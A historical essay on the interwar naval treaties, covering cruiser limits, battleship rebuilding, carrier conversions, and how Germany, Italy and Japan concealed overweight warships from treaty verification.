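| | Treaty cruisers | Smaller ships with similar guns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| British Empire | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Japan | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| France | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Italy | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The British figure includes two ships for Australia. Japan started first, in late 1922, with four ships rated at 7,100 tons. The United States did not lay down its first, the *Pensacola*, until October 1926, because Congress was slow to pay for the ships it had authorised. By June 1927 Japan had started ten of its twelve ships and the United States had started two.

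These dates support both Costlow's worry about who would win the new contest and Jordan's reply that the United States fell behind by its own choice.

### Geneva, 1927

President Coolidge hoped to avoid paying for cruisers by extending the Washington ratio to them. When the conference opened at Geneva on 20 June 1927, the American delegates proposed 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for the United States and Britain, and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. They later said they would accept no more than 400,000 tons.

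Britain wanted 70 cruisers, totalling about 600,000 tons. Fifteen would be large ships with 8-inch guns. The other 55 would be light cruisers, with any new ones limited to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. The Americans wanted up to 25 large cruisers and had little use for small ones. They also insisted on parity, the right to a cruiser fleet as large as Britain's. To match the British total, they would have had to ask Congress for a huge building programme; otherwise they would have had to accept a smaller fleet in practice.

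Admiral John Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland, explained how Britain had arrived at 70 cruisers. A battle fleet needed five cruisers for every three capital ships, so Britain's 15 capital ships needed 25. That left 45 to protect trade, of which 12 would be refitting or refuelling at any time. The remaining 33 had to cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, or about one ship for every 2,500 miles. Jellicoe also admitted that the navy could not stop raiders from reaching ports outside the Mediterranean. Fanning points out that this undermined the argument, because it was hard to see why 70 was the right total if 33 cruisers could not protect the routes.

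The quarrel over guns was about geography as well as numbers, and each country proposed as a general rule the kind of ship that suited it best. Britain had bases all over the world, so it could manage with smaller ships of shorter range. It also had several dozen merchant ships that could carry 6-inch guns in wartime, and the Washington treaty allowed owners to strengthen merchant ships' decks in peacetime for guns of up to that size. These ships would be a useful reserve if most cruisers had 6-inch guns, but they would be nearly helpless against a cruiser with 8-inch guns.

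In mid-July British and Japanese delegates worked out a compromise. Britain and the United States could each have up to 500,000 tons of cruisers, destroyers and other surface ships below the capital-ship class, and Japan could have 325,000. Britain and the United States would each have 12 large cruisers and Japan would have 8, and new light cruisers would carry only 6-inch guns. The American delegation advised Washington to reject the compromise. Rear Admiral Frank Schofield, its most influential naval adviser, had already told a colleague that he would rather break up the conference than sacrifice national interests.

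The British cabinet also disliked the compromise and called its delegates home to consult. Churchill thought the Americans wanted parity for prestige and would probably not build up to it if Britain built slowly. He and Beatty persuaded the cabinet to insist on the 6-inch gun for light cruisers. The conference ended without a treaty on 4 August, and Lord Cecil, one of the two leading British delegates, resigned from the cabinet in disgust. American shipbuilders had paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to attend and attack the British case in the press, but Fanning concludes that he made little difference.

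Churchill had misjudged the Americans. In February 1929 Congress authorised fifteen more large cruisers.

### Two kinds of cruiser

Ramsay MacDonald, who became British prime minister again in 1929, and President Herbert Hoover settled the outline of a cruiser agreement before the London conference met. Britain reduced its demand from 70 cruisers to 50. The text of the 1930 treaty at NavWeaps divides cruisers into two classes by gun caliber, each with its own tonnage limit. Those with guns above 6.1 inches became known as heavy cruisers and the rest as light cruisers.

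| | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers, number | 18 | 15 | 12 | 67% |
| Heavy cruisers, tons | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers, tons | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers, tons | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines, tons | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total tons | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

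The heavy-cruiser limits held Britain and Japan almost exactly to the ships they had already built or started. Japan's limit of 108,400 tons was the combined rated size of its twelve ships, eight of 10,000 tons and four of 7,100. Britain's fifteen were also built or under construction, and only the United States could start more.

A provision about the last three American heavy cruisers settled the Geneva quarrel over parity. The United States could have 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each one it chose not to build. Giving up all three would bring its cruiser total to about 339,000 tons, the same as Britain's, while building them would give it more 8-inch guns but only 323,500 tons.

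The Geneva talks had been of some use. Their technical committee had agreed that ordinary destroyers should not exceed 1,500 tons, and that larger ones of up to 1,850 tons could make up 16 per cent of a navy's destroyer tonnage. All three figures are in the 1930 treaty.

Japan's share of heavy cruisers was the hardest problem. Its navy again wanted 70 per cent of the American total, and the Americans again offered 60. Senator David Reed and Ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo reached a compromise that Dingman, in his history for the U.S. Naval Institute, calls lawyer-like. Japan formally accepted 60 per cent, but the United States agreed to finish its last three heavy cruisers no earlier than 1936, 1937 and 1938. Japan would have 72 per cent of the American tonnage in 1935, when 15 American ships would be in service, and then about 68, 64 and 60 per cent as the last three were finished. The treaty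 required a new conference in 1935 and was to expire at the end of 1936, so Japan would have a chance to renegotiate before the ratio fell below 70 per cent.

The treaty limited the guns of light cruisers but kept the old 10,000-ton ceiling on their size. Navies soon built light cruisers as big as heavy ones, including Japan's *Mogami* class and the American *Brooklyn* class, with fifteen guns of about 6 inches on each ship. The 1936 treaty closed this gap with its 8,000-ton limit.

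### Rebuilding the old battleships

A navy that could not replace its battleships had good reason to improve them. The 1922 treaty allowed it to add up to 3,000 tons to each ship for defence against aircraft and submarines. Navies used this allowance to thicken deck armour and to add bulges, which were hollow compartments along the hull that absorbed the blast of a torpedo. The treaty prohibited changes to the side armour and to the number, calibre or "general type of mounting" of the main guns, but it let France and Italy, whose battleships were older and weaker, fit larger guns and more armour within the same weight allowance.

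For the 39 capital ships that the three largest navies kept in their fighting fleets after 1930, the allowance came to 117,000 tons, more than the weight of three new battleships. It added less fighting power than new ships would have, because the weight had to go into protection. But the restriction was looser than it looked, because thicker decks, for example, also kept out shells falling steeply at long range. Naval Gazing says the delegates seem not to have realised this.

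A dispute soon arose over gun elevation, the maximum angle to which a gun can be raised. Better aiming had made it practical to fight at greater distances, but the mountings on many older ships could not raise their guns high enough. Ignoring air resistance, changing a mounting so that its gun could fire at 30 degrees instead of 15 would increase the gun's range by 73 per cent.

The treaty does not mention gun elevation, so an increase was allowed only if a mounting that tilted further was still the same general type. In Naval Gazing's brief account, the Americans at first thought the treaty prohibited the change but later adopted the British view that it did not. The subject stayed sensitive, and after the Geneva conference failed there were rumours that the United States was increasing the elevation of its guns.

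By the 1930s several navies were rebuilding old ships on a scale the negotiators had probably not imagined. Japan gave its four *Kongo* class battlecruisers new engines and a speed of about 30 knots. It had partly disarmed one of them, the *Hiyei*, under the London treaty and restored it after the limits expired. Italy used its special permission to rebuild the *Conte di Cavour* and *Giulio Cesare*, replacing each ship's thirteen 12-inch guns with ten 12.6-inch guns and raising its speed from about 21 knots to 27. Britain and the United States also rebuilt some of their ships. A refit could make an old battleship much faster and better protected from above, but the hull and most of the side armour were still those of a ship designed before or during the First World War.

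### Battlecruisers with flight decks

The 1922 treaty limited new aircraft carriers to 27,000 tons each, but let each country convert two capital ships it would otherwise have to scrap into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The stated aim was to save money. The United States chose the unfinished battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan chose the battlecruisers *Akagi* and *Amagi*, but the earthquake of September 1923 wrecked the *Amagi*, and the navy converted the battleship *Kaga* instead.

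American designers could not make good carriers out of these hulls within 33,000 tons, so the finished ships displaced about 36,000. The navy justified the excess with the refit clause, which allowed 3,000 tons for protection on carriers as well as battleships. It argued that this allowance could be added to the conversion limit. The argument was weak, because the clause refers to "existing tonnage" and the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were not yet finished. For most of their careers the navy listed them at 33,000 tons, with a note about the extra weight.

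The official figure helped the United States because every ton counted towards its carrier limit of 135,000 tons. At 33,000 tons each, the two ships left 69,000 tons for other carriers, compared with 63,000 if they had been counted at 36,000 tons each.

A second gap was that the 1922 definition of a carrier covered only ships over 10,000 tons, so smaller ones did not count towards a country's total. In 1929 Japan laid down the *Ryujo*, which it had designed to stay below that size. The 1930 London treaty redefined a carrier as a warship of any size built only to carry aircraft.

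Fanning goes too far in calling the battleship holiday a sham because the navies turned some ships into carriers instead of scrapping them. The United States and Japan converted four hulls and gave up the rest, and a carrier with a few 8-inch guns could not do a battleship's job in the 1920s. No one yet knew what the four ships could do with better aircraft.

### How much the cruisers replaced

The United States, Britain and Japan cancelled about 980,000 tons of capital ships that they had begun or ordered by 1922. The 38 cruisers with 8-inch guns that they laid down by the end of 1930 came to about 365,000 tons, or 37 per cent of the cancelled tonnage. This figure overstates how much building the treaty diverted to cruisers, because all three navies would have needed some cruisers anyway. Britain wanted 70, and Japan's 1920 programme already included 12.

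The cruisers were also much weaker ton for ton. The *Pensacola*'s ten guns fired about 2,500 pounds of shell at once. The battleship *Maryland*'s eight 16-inch guns fired nearly 17,000 pounds, almost seven times as much from a ship a little over three times the size. The *Maryland*'s armour would keep out most 8-inch shells, while almost any hit from a 16-inch gun could wreck a treaty cruiser.

Japan still hoped to get some of a battleship's value from its cruisers. Asada, quoted by Costlow, describes them as faster and more heavily gunned than their American counterparts. Japanese planners expected the American fleet to cross the Pacific and intended to wear it down on the way with submarines, carrier aircraft and night torpedo attacks. The navy needed cruisers to break through the screen of smaller ships around the American battleships. If the plan worked, the Japanese battle fleet would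 still have to fight the final battle, but against a weaker opponent.

Cruisers occasionally did better against battleships than their designers could have expected. In a night battle off Guadalcanal in November 1942, the American heavy cruiser *San Francisco* fired at the rebuilt Japanese battleship *Hiyei* from very short range, which few admirals would have planned to do, and helped to disable its steering. Aircraft attacked *Hiyei* the next day, and it sank.

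Cruisers therefore replaced the forbidden ships only in part, mainly in scouting, raiding and protecting trade. Competition did move to cruisers, as Krepon says, but it was smaller and cheaper than the competition the treaty had stopped. Governments also managed to limit it, although that took eight years and a failed conference.

### Did the limits create carrier aviation?

The military historian John Kuehn argues that the treaties made the US Navy better. In *Agents of Innovation* (2009), a U.S. Naval Institute interview about his book of the same name, he rejects Morison's view that the treaties were uniformly bad for naval innovation. His main evidence is the American response to the freeze on Pacific bases. War plans still required the fleet to retake the Philippines and blockade Japan, so the General Board planned a fleet that could carry its own support, including floating dry docks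 to repair ships far from home.

In a review of Kuehn's *Agents of Innovation*, Pearlman (2010) adds that battleships had nearly reached their technical limit by 1918, while carriers and submarines still had room to improve. He argues that the treaty, by stopping battleship construction, pushed the navy to put more money and thought into these more promising types. He considers Kuehn's case proved.

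One of Kuehn's own examples, the "flying-deck cruiser", is less impressive because the US Navy never built one. The 1930 treaty allowed a navy to fit flight decks to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage, and American designers spent years on a design that was half cruiser and half carrier.

The main objection is that naval aviation was already advancing before the treaty. In 1919 Congress authorised converting a coal ship into the first American carrier, the *Langley*, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation*. The U.S. Navy lists six carriers that were in service or under construction when the treaty was negotiated, four of them British. The Americans had based their first carrier plans on British designs, so the idea had spread between navies before the treaty limited battleships.

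Another difficulty is that all three navies signed the same treaty but did not make equal use of aircraft. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* describes their technical opportunities as similar. The Americans and Japanese embraced carriers, while the British, who had started with a lead, adapted too slowly. A dissertation on the Japanese case, *Japan's "Carrier Revolution" in the Interwar Period*, finds that technology and outside pressures started the shift to carriers, but that changes in the navy's organisation sped it up. There is also a reason to give the treaty less credit in the American case, since Pearlman himself credits the openness of the General Board, which he contrasts with the rigid hierarchies and factions of the British and Japanese navies.

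The treaty probably brought large carriers into service sooner. Without it, the hulls of the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* would most likely have become battlecruisers or scrap. The two ships joined the fleet as carriers in late 1927, and the next American carrier, the *Ranger*, was not ready until 1934. Without the conversions, American officers might have spent those years learning from the slow, experimental *Langley* alone. Congress could have paid for other carriers, but it probably would not have, since it was reluctant to pay for cruisers in the 1920s.

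Kuehn's case is strongest on bases, because the freeze affected the three navies differently. Only the United States had to plan a war across the Pacific without a major base beyond Hawaii, and the American navy was the one that learned to bring dry docks with it.

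## Overweight ships and what rival governments could see

Most of the shipbuilding that replaced battleship construction was legal, but some violated the treaties. The treaties gave foreign officials no right to enter a shipyard, weigh a hull or measure a gun. Governments told each other what they were building, and each navy compared those reports with whatever it could learn for itself.

### What governments had to report

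Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, a government replacing a capital ship or aircraft carrier had to tell the other signatories the dates on which it authorised the new ship, laid the keel and finished the work. It also had to report the ship's standard displacement, length at the waterline, greatest width at or below the waterline, and mean draught (how deep the hull sits in the water). If its yards built a warship for a country outside the treaty, it had to report the contract date, the keel date and the same measurements.

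The list did not cover guns, armour, engines or speed. It also left out a navy's own cruisers, where competition was strongest. The 1930 treaty extended reporting to most smaller warships and added the calibre of the largest gun.

Rivals could check a ship's declared weight against its dimensions. A naval architect who knows the length, beam and draught, and can guess the shape of the underwater hull, can estimate the ship's weight. Anyone with a view of the dock can estimate length and beam. Draught is harder to judge because it changes by several feet as a ship takes on fuel and ammunition.

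The 1936 treaty (text at NavWeaps) added a requirement for advance notice. In the first four months of each year, every signatory had to send the others its building programme, listing the number of ships of each type and the calibre of their largest guns. At least four months before laying a keel, a signatory had to send the others 15 details of the ship, including its horsepower, speed, fuel, torpedo tubes and main guns. An important change to any of these details restarted the four-month wait. No signatory could lay down a ship that it had left out of its programme. The others had to keep the details confidential until the builder published them.

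A longer list of declared figures makes lying harder because the figures have to be consistent with each other. For example, a hull of a given size and horsepower can reach only a certain speed. Shipping Wonders of the World, a British magazine of the period, counted this exchange of figures among the outstanding achievements of the 1936 conference and called earlier efforts "only partly successful".

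Germany exchanged similar information with Britain under the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of June 1935, which let Germany build a fleet up to 35 per cent as strong as Britain's. According to Warshipsresearch (2025), a naval history blog, Captain Erwin Wassner, the German naval attaché in London, declared the battleships that became the *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* at 26,000 tons each, with a draught of 7.5 metres and 28-centimetre (11-inch) guns. The finished ships displaced about 32,000 tons each.

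Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German heavy cruisers Blücher and Admiral Hipper* (2025) gives another declaration, from November 1935, in which Wassner put the two ships at exactly 10,000 tons, with a draught of 4.7 metres. The finished ships displaced about 14,000 tons. Germany followed the procedure but gave figures that were wrong by 23 and 40 per cent.

### What navies found out for themselves

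Ships were easy to count, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) collects government views from the time on this point. A French delegate at the Washington Conference remarked that a country could hardly prepare a dockyard and lay a keel without the world knowing. The British Admiralty expected to hear before long, "from one source or another", of any new battleship or submarine.

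Much of the information was public, since parliaments voted money for warships and newspapers reported launches. Naval attachés, officers posted to embassies, visited shipyards when their hosts allowed it and otherwise watched from outside.

Accidents also exposed overweight ships. In 1936 an aviation fuel explosion damaged the bow of the Italian cruiser *Gorizia*, which went into dock at the British base at Gibraltar. The dockyard staff could measure the hull and found that the ship was well over 10,000 tons. Britain made no public protest.

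Code-breaking had helped the Americans at the 1921 talks, and it still revealed details that observers on shore could not see. American naval code-breakers later said they had read a 1936 report on the trials of the rebuilt *Nagato*. It showed that the battleship was faster than the US Navy had assumed, just as American designers were deciding how fast to make their own new battleships.

### Declared and actual tonnages

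| Class and completion dates | Declared (tons) | Actual (tons) | Excess | Planned or grew | Treaty in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zara*, Italy, 1931–32 | 10,000 | about 11,500 | 15% | Planned | 1922 |
| *Myoko*, Japan, 1928–29 | 10,000 | about 11,000 | 10% | Grew | 1922 |
| *Mogami*, Japan, 1935–37 | 8,500 | about 11,000 | 30% | Partly planned, then grew | 1922 and 1930, until the end of 1936 |
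| *Littorio*, Italy, 1940 | 35,000 | about 40,700 | 16% | Partly planned, then grew | 1922, until the end of 1936 |
| *Bismarck*, Germany, 1940 | 35,000 | 41,700–43,300 | 19–24% | Planned | Anglo-German agreement of 1935 |

Italian admirals wanted the *Zara* class to have much thicker armour than other treaty cruisers. Their designers could not provide it within 10,000 tons, and the navy built the ships over the limit anyway. Italian designers also accepted early on that the *Littorio* would exceed the 35,000-ton limit for battleships, and its weight kept increasing after that. The excess weight of Japan's *Myoko* class was closer to accidental. Its chief designer had kept near the limit, but the naval staff then insisted on adding torpedo tubes, and the hulls also came out heavier than he had calculated.

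Navypedia's *Bismarck battleships* lists the *Bismarck* at 41,700 tons, and Battleship Bismarck Website's *Bismarck Technical Characteristics* lists it at 43,978 metric tons, or about 43,300 of the tons used in the treaties. The figures probably differ because the sources count different amounts of ammunition and equipment. Both are far above the treaty limit.

Navies that tried to comply also missed the limit, sometimes by building ships that were too light. The first American treaty cruisers came out about 900 tons under the limit, and the *Nelson* was also under its allowance. But the United States also had two overweight carriers, the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. A small excess was therefore poor evidence of bad faith, so it was awkward to complain about.

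### The *Mogami* class

Japan's twelve heavy cruisers used up its heavy-cruiser allowance under the 1930 treaty, so it could add only light cruisers, with guns of no more than 6.1 inches. By retiring old ships, it could build about 51,000 tons of new ones before the end of 1936. The navy divided this tonnage among six ships of roughly 8,500 tons each, and the first four became the *Mogami* class.

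The naval staff wanted each ship to have fifteen 6.1-inch guns, twelve torpedo tubes, a speed of 37 knots and enough armour to keep 8-inch shells out of the magazines. This could not fit into 8,500 tons, so the designers aimed for about 9,500, and even that required making the hull very light and welding much of it. When Japan announced the ship's features, the head of British warship design is said to have remarked that the Japanese were either lying or building in cardboard.

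During trials in 1935, the Japanese cruiser *Mogami*'s welds cracked and its hull bent enough to jam some of its turrets. That September a typhoon damaged several Japanese warships, and the navy took the *Mogami* and its sister *Mikuma* out of service to strengthen them. It riveted on extra plates and added bulges to make the ships more stable. These changes raised each ship's weight to about 11,000 tons, above the 10,000-ton treaty limit for any cruiser. At that weight, the four ships of the class totaled about 44,000 tons, but they counted as 34,000 against Japan's allowance.

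To get around the treaty, Japanese designers also planned the turrets so that the navy could later replace each set of three 6.1-inch guns with two 8-inch guns. The navy made the exchange in 1939 and 1940, which left each ship with ten guns instead of fifteen but raised the weight of a full salvo from about 1,850 pounds to about 2,770. Eight of the discarded turrets went to the battleships *Yamato* and *Musashi* as secondary armament.

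Replacing the guns was legal because the treaties had expired. Until the end of 1936 the ships had 6.1-inch guns, so an inspector who measured the guns would have found nothing wrong. He would have needed the turret drawings to see what the navy intended. Japan finished the last two of the six cruisers, the *Tone* and *Chikuma*, with 8-inch guns from the start. Western reference books were slow to record the change to the *Mogami* class.

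### Four and a half feet of hull

In July 1936, Germany gave Britain figures for the *Bismarck* of 35,000 tons, a beam of 118 feet and a draught of 26 feet, according to an unsigned article in Weapons and Warfare. The beam was correct, but the ship's draught at standard displacement was 9.33 metres (30.6 feet), according to the Battleship Bismarck Website.

The same site gives the hull's waterline area as 5,740 square metres, so each extra foot of draught meant about 1,765 tons of extra weight. The missing 4.6 feet therefore come to about 8,100 tons. Subtracting them from 43,300 leaves about 35,200, almost exactly the declared figure. German officials had apparently calculated the draught of a 35,000-ton ship of that shape and reported it, so a British designer who checked the declared draught against the declared weight would have found that they agreed.

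The Admiralty's chief designer noticed that the hull was unusually wide and shallow. He concluded that Germany meant to use the ship against the Soviet Union in the Baltic, and some senior officers agreed. By early 1937 others in naval intelligence thought the Germans were probably lying, and that a larger, deeper ship would suit raiding in the Atlantic.

Captain Troubridge, the British naval attaché in Berlin, wrote in December 1936 that Germany would abandon the naval agreement when the time was right, but not yet. The embassy left that sentence out of the copy for the Foreign Office, although the head of naval intelligence saw it. Troubridge later recalled that a British diplomat in Hamburg had reported after the *Bismarck*'s launch that the ship was "drawing a good deal more than she should".

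*Weapons and Warfare* attributes the failure to follow this up to politics. The government wanted good relations with Hitler, and proof of cheating would have forced it to consider larger and more expensive ships. This is plausible, but the article cites no documents for it. The Admiralty also had a technical reason to believe the declaration, since it was designing its own fast, well-armoured battleship of 35,000 tons. American naval intelligence had no better source and also put the ship at 35,000 tons before the war.

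German leaders continued to understate the *Bismarck*'s size in public. Papers Past's *First Big Battleship Launched by Hitler* reports that in February 1939 Hitler told a crowd of 50,000 that the ship was the first of a squadron of 35,000-ton battleships. International Maritime Museum Hamburg's *Battleship Bismarck sunk 80 years ago* (2021) says the design exceeded the tonnage limit from the start, and describes the German Admiralty as gambling. The 1936 treaty had an escalator clause that allowed the limit to be raised, and the signatories raised it in 1938, two years before the *Bismarck* was finished.

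The ship's weight remained uncertain even after it was sunk. A press analysis from September 1941, preserved by the National Library of New Zealand, compared its reported dimensions with those of other battleships. The analysis found no support for rumours of 50,000 tons and put the standard displacement at "perhaps as much as 40,000 tons". According to *Weapons and Warfare*, the British learned only after the war that the ship displaced 50,900 tons fully loaded.

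### Behind the rope screens

Japan laid down the *Yamato* at Kure in November 1937. This broke no treaty, because Japan had already left all the naval treaties. The ship displaced about 62,000 tons and carried nine 18.1-inch guns, which official papers described as 16-inch. Workers hung screens of rope matting around the hulls of the *Yamato* and its sister ship, the *Musashi*. At Nagasaki, where the British and American consulates overlooked the harbour, the navy put up a warehouse to block their view of the *Musashi*. It also hid part of the cost in the budgets of smaller ships that it never intended to build.

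Foreign governments still found out that Japan was building very large battleships, but they underestimated the ships' size. The usual view, like Duff Cooper's, was still that Japan was building 16-inch guns. British and American estimates of the ships' displacement mostly stayed between 40,000 and 45,000 tons. The US Navy confirmed the calibre of the guns only after Japan surrendered.

Analysts had few shipyard visits and little useful code-breaking to go on, so they tended to assume that Japan would build roughly what their own navies would. American battleships had to fit through the Panama Canal, whose locks were 110 feet wide. Japanese planners made the *Yamato* much wider because they expected the Americans to have trouble matching it. The longer the Americans underestimated the ship, the later they would begin to respond.

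Secrecy also caused false alarms. Western navies came to believe that Japan was building a class of large cruisers with 12-inch guns, but no such cruisers existed. Without declarations to check, they could no longer even be sure how many ships there were.

### A hull and its contents

In a 1932 memorandum quoted by Coe and Vaynman, the Admiralty said inspectors were not needed to check the number of ships or the size of their guns, since nobody could seriously doubt the facts. It accepted that spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but thought that "large excess would be readily detected".

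No signatory is known to have secretly completed an extra capital ship while the treaties were in force. An extra battleship would have been hard to hide because it would have needed its own slipway, crew and moorings.

The Admiralty was too confident that it could detect excess weight. Extra tonnage needed no extra slipway or crew, and the few feet of draught it added were hidden under water. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide an excess of about 30 per cent by reporting a false draught, and that anything larger would become increasingly obvious. The *Admiral Hipper* was 40 per cent overweight, which suggests that the limit was sometimes higher.

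A government could understate a ship's size only so far. When Germany first planned the *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*, it considered passing them off as 10,000-ton ships. Admiral Erich Raeder, the former head of the German navy, agreed at his Nuremberg trial that any foreign expert would have noticed the difference on sight, according to testimony on the Battleship Bismarck Website.

The claim about guns was odd, because the Admiralty had once hidden the size of its own. Papers Past's *Germans Hoaxed* reports a German historian's account of the *Invincible* and its two sister ships, which Britain ordered in 1905. The British press published false details, apparently supplied by the Admiralty, and German officials concluded that the ships would have 9.2-inch guns, when in fact they had 12-inch guns. Thirty years later, Japan also hid the calibre of the *Yamato*'s guns. A foreign observer could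 count a ship's guns from a distance, but judging their calibre to within two inches was much harder.

### Enough openness, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman use the naval treaties to explain why governments managed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. In their theory, a state that might arm in secret has to let its rival see enough to catch cheating, without revealing weaknesses that the rival could use to attack or outbuild it. If no level of openness meets both requirements, the two states will not reach a deal. A scheme for checking AI training would have to meet the same requirements.

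The second requirement matters only if the watcher needs the other side's help. If its own intelligence is good enough, the two can make what the authors call a closed deal. In slightly simplified notation, this is possible when:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, G is how much better off the cheat would be after succeeding than after being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating. S is what the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or a war, and τ is the chance that the watcher notices arming that has not yet succeeded. δ makes future gains count for slightly less than present ones.

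Suppose G is one and a half times S, and ignore k and δ. A battleship takes about three years to build, so assume secret building has a 1 in 36 chance of success each month. The watcher needs only a 1.4 per cent chance of noticing it each month. If secret arming has a 50 per cent chance of success each month, as it might when a factory can switch quickly from airliners to bombers, the watcher also needs a 50 per cent chance of noticing it. Slow construction therefore made up for a good deal of poor intelligence.

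Inspections would have been much less welcome. The Admiralty feared they would show how far Britain's stocks of war material had run down, which its minister called "the bareness of the cupboard". France might then doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* notes that some Cold War nuclear treaties also relied on each side's own intelligence.

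The theory fits the number of battleships well, but Coe and Vaynman overstate how closed the naval deals were. They say the treaties had no provision for cooperative monitoring, yet they count voluntary reports as a form of cooperation, and both the 1922 and 1936 treaties required reports. In 1922 the reports added little to what a rival could learn by watching. By 1936 the signatories accepted a fair amount of openness, telling each other a ship's speed and armament before they laid its keel. Japan had much more to lose from such an exchange because its plans for the *Yamato* depended on surprise.

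Tonnage limits are harder for the theory to explain, since governments signed them without being able to check them closely. The theory can explain this if the gain from cheating was small. Building a ship 15 per cent over the limit made that ship somewhat better, whereas a secret battleship would have added a whole ship to the fleet.

### Whether cheating changed the balance

Cheating did not change the balance in battleships while the treaties lasted, because the overweight *Littorio* and *Bismarck* did not enter service until 1940. The *Bismarck*'s extra weight made it more dangerous to any single British ship, and in May 1941 it sank the *Hood*. But Germany had very few battleships, so the much larger British fleet could bring up more ships, and it sank the *Bismarck* three days later.

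Japan's cruisers mattered more. Its smaller heavy cruisers and the *Myoko*, *Takao* and *Mogami* classes were overweight by roughly 24,000 tons in total, about 12 per cent of Japan's cruiser allowance under the 1930 treaty. Adding this excess to the allowance raises it from 65 to about 72 per cent of the American one. By this rough estimate, Japan had quietly reached the 70 per cent that its admirals had failed to win at the conference.

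The extra weight made Japan's cruisers better without adding to their number. Larger guns mattered more. Once the *Mogami* class had its new turrets and the *Tone* and *Chikuma* were complete, Japan had 18 heavy cruisers, as many as the 1930 treaty had allowed the United States, which had to divide its ships between two oceans. This gives some support to the view that the limits favoured Japan. But stricter checks on tonnage would not have prevented the change in guns, because Japan was free to fit larger ones once the treaties expired.

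## Outside builders, withdrawal and rearmament

Japan could fit larger guns to its cruisers after 1936 because it had lawfully ended the treaties with two years' notice. The building holiday had come under strain earlier in Europe, where Germany, which had never signed the Washington treaty, had started building an unusual ship.

### A 10,000-ton ship with 11-inch guns

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles left Germany with six old battleships and six light cruisers. Germany could replace a battleship after twenty years, but only with a ship of 10,000 tons or less. The Allies assumed that any replacement would be a slow coast-defence ship. They wrote no gun limit into the treaty, although their control commission had the power to regulate guns.

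The German navy spent much of the 1920s deciding what kind of ship to build within a 10,000-ton limit. One early design was a slow, heavily armoured ship with four 15-inch guns, and another was a 32-knot cruiser with 8-inch guns. In 1927 the navy settled on six 11-inch guns, partly because larger ones might have provoked the Allies. Many Germans opposed the project, and the Social Democrats fought the 1928 election on the slogan "Food not Panzerkreuzer" (armoured cruisers). Germany laid down the *Deutschland* in February 1929. Diesel engines and a mostly welded hull saved a lot of weight, but the ship was still about 600 tons over the limit.

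The British called Germany's Deutschland a pocket battleship. It outgunned every treaty cruiser and could outrun most battleships. The United States, Britain and Japan could not have started a ship like it before 1937, because the Washington definition made any new ship with guns above 8 inches a capital ship, and the treaties barred them from starting capital ships until then.

When the Allies learned the details of the German design, they tried to stop its construction. Germany offered to halt work if it could join the Washington treaty with 125,000 tons of capital ships, about 24 per cent of the British ceiling. Britain and the United States were willing to make concessions, but France refused any change to the Versailles terms. The design broke no rule on paper, so the Allies could not forbid it.

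### France and Italy use their allowances

France and Italy still had the right to build 70,000 tons each, which they had left unused since 1927.

| | Keel laid | Declared tons | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deutschland*, Germany | February 1929 | 10,000 | six 11-inch |
| *Dunkerque*, France | December 1932 | 26,500 | eight 13-inch |
| *Littorio*, Italy | October 1934 | 35,000 | nine 15-inch |
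| *Richelieu*, France | October 1935 | 35,000 | eight 15-inch |

France also helped start this sequence. In 1926 its naval staff asked for a 17,500-ton ship to hunt Italy's new heavy cruisers. France could have built four ships of that size within its 70,000 tons. After the London conference, the staff considered 23,333-ton ships, which would have allowed three. But the armour on these designs could not keep out the *Deutschland*'s shells. Under pressure from parliament, the navy asked for thicker armour and larger guns, and the design grew to 26,500 tons.

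In May 1934 Italy announced two battleships of 35,000 tons each, which nominally used its whole allowance and actually exceeded it somewhat. They far outclassed France's *Dunkerque*, which was already under construction. France thought it too late to redesign the second ship of that class, the *Strasbourg*, beyond adding some side armour, and designed the *Richelieu* as its main response.

The *Richelieu* exceeded France's allowance under the 1930 treaty. The treaty left France 70,000 tons, of which the first two ships had used 53,000, and the *Richelieu* needed another 35,000. The original Washington tables would have permitted the ship. The 1930 treaty postponed the later instalments in those tables, but it was to bind France only once France had ratified it, so it is arguable whether the *Richelieu* broke a treaty.

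In under seven years, a ship that the Washington rules did not cover had helped prompt France and Italy to add five new battleships to their programmes. The three largest navies could not build new battleships in response.

### Thirty-five per cent

Britain negotiated with Germany directly. The U.S. Department of State's *The Anglo-German Naval Agreement, June 18, 1935* dates the start of the talks to 4 June, and two weeks later the two governments exchanged notes. In the Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935), Samuel Hoare accepted a German proposal to keep the German fleet at or below 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's total tonnage. In principle the ratio applied to each type of ship except submarines. Germany could have 45 per cent of the British submarine tonnage, or up to 100 per cent after giving notice and discussing it.

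Thirty-five per cent of Britain's Washington ceiling is 183,750 tons of capital ships. That is more than the 175,000 tons allowed to France, which had refused to let Germany have 125,000.

Germany promised to keep to the ratio whatever other countries built, but its allowance would grow with the British fleet, since every 100 tons that Britain added entitled Germany to another 35. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Joachim von Ribbentrop after the Conclusion of the German-British Naval Treaty*, the British government hoped to avoid a race like the one before 1914 while keeping its supremacy at sea, but before the end of June Hitler had assured Admiral Raeder that Germany would eventually bring its navy to full strength and use it against Britain.

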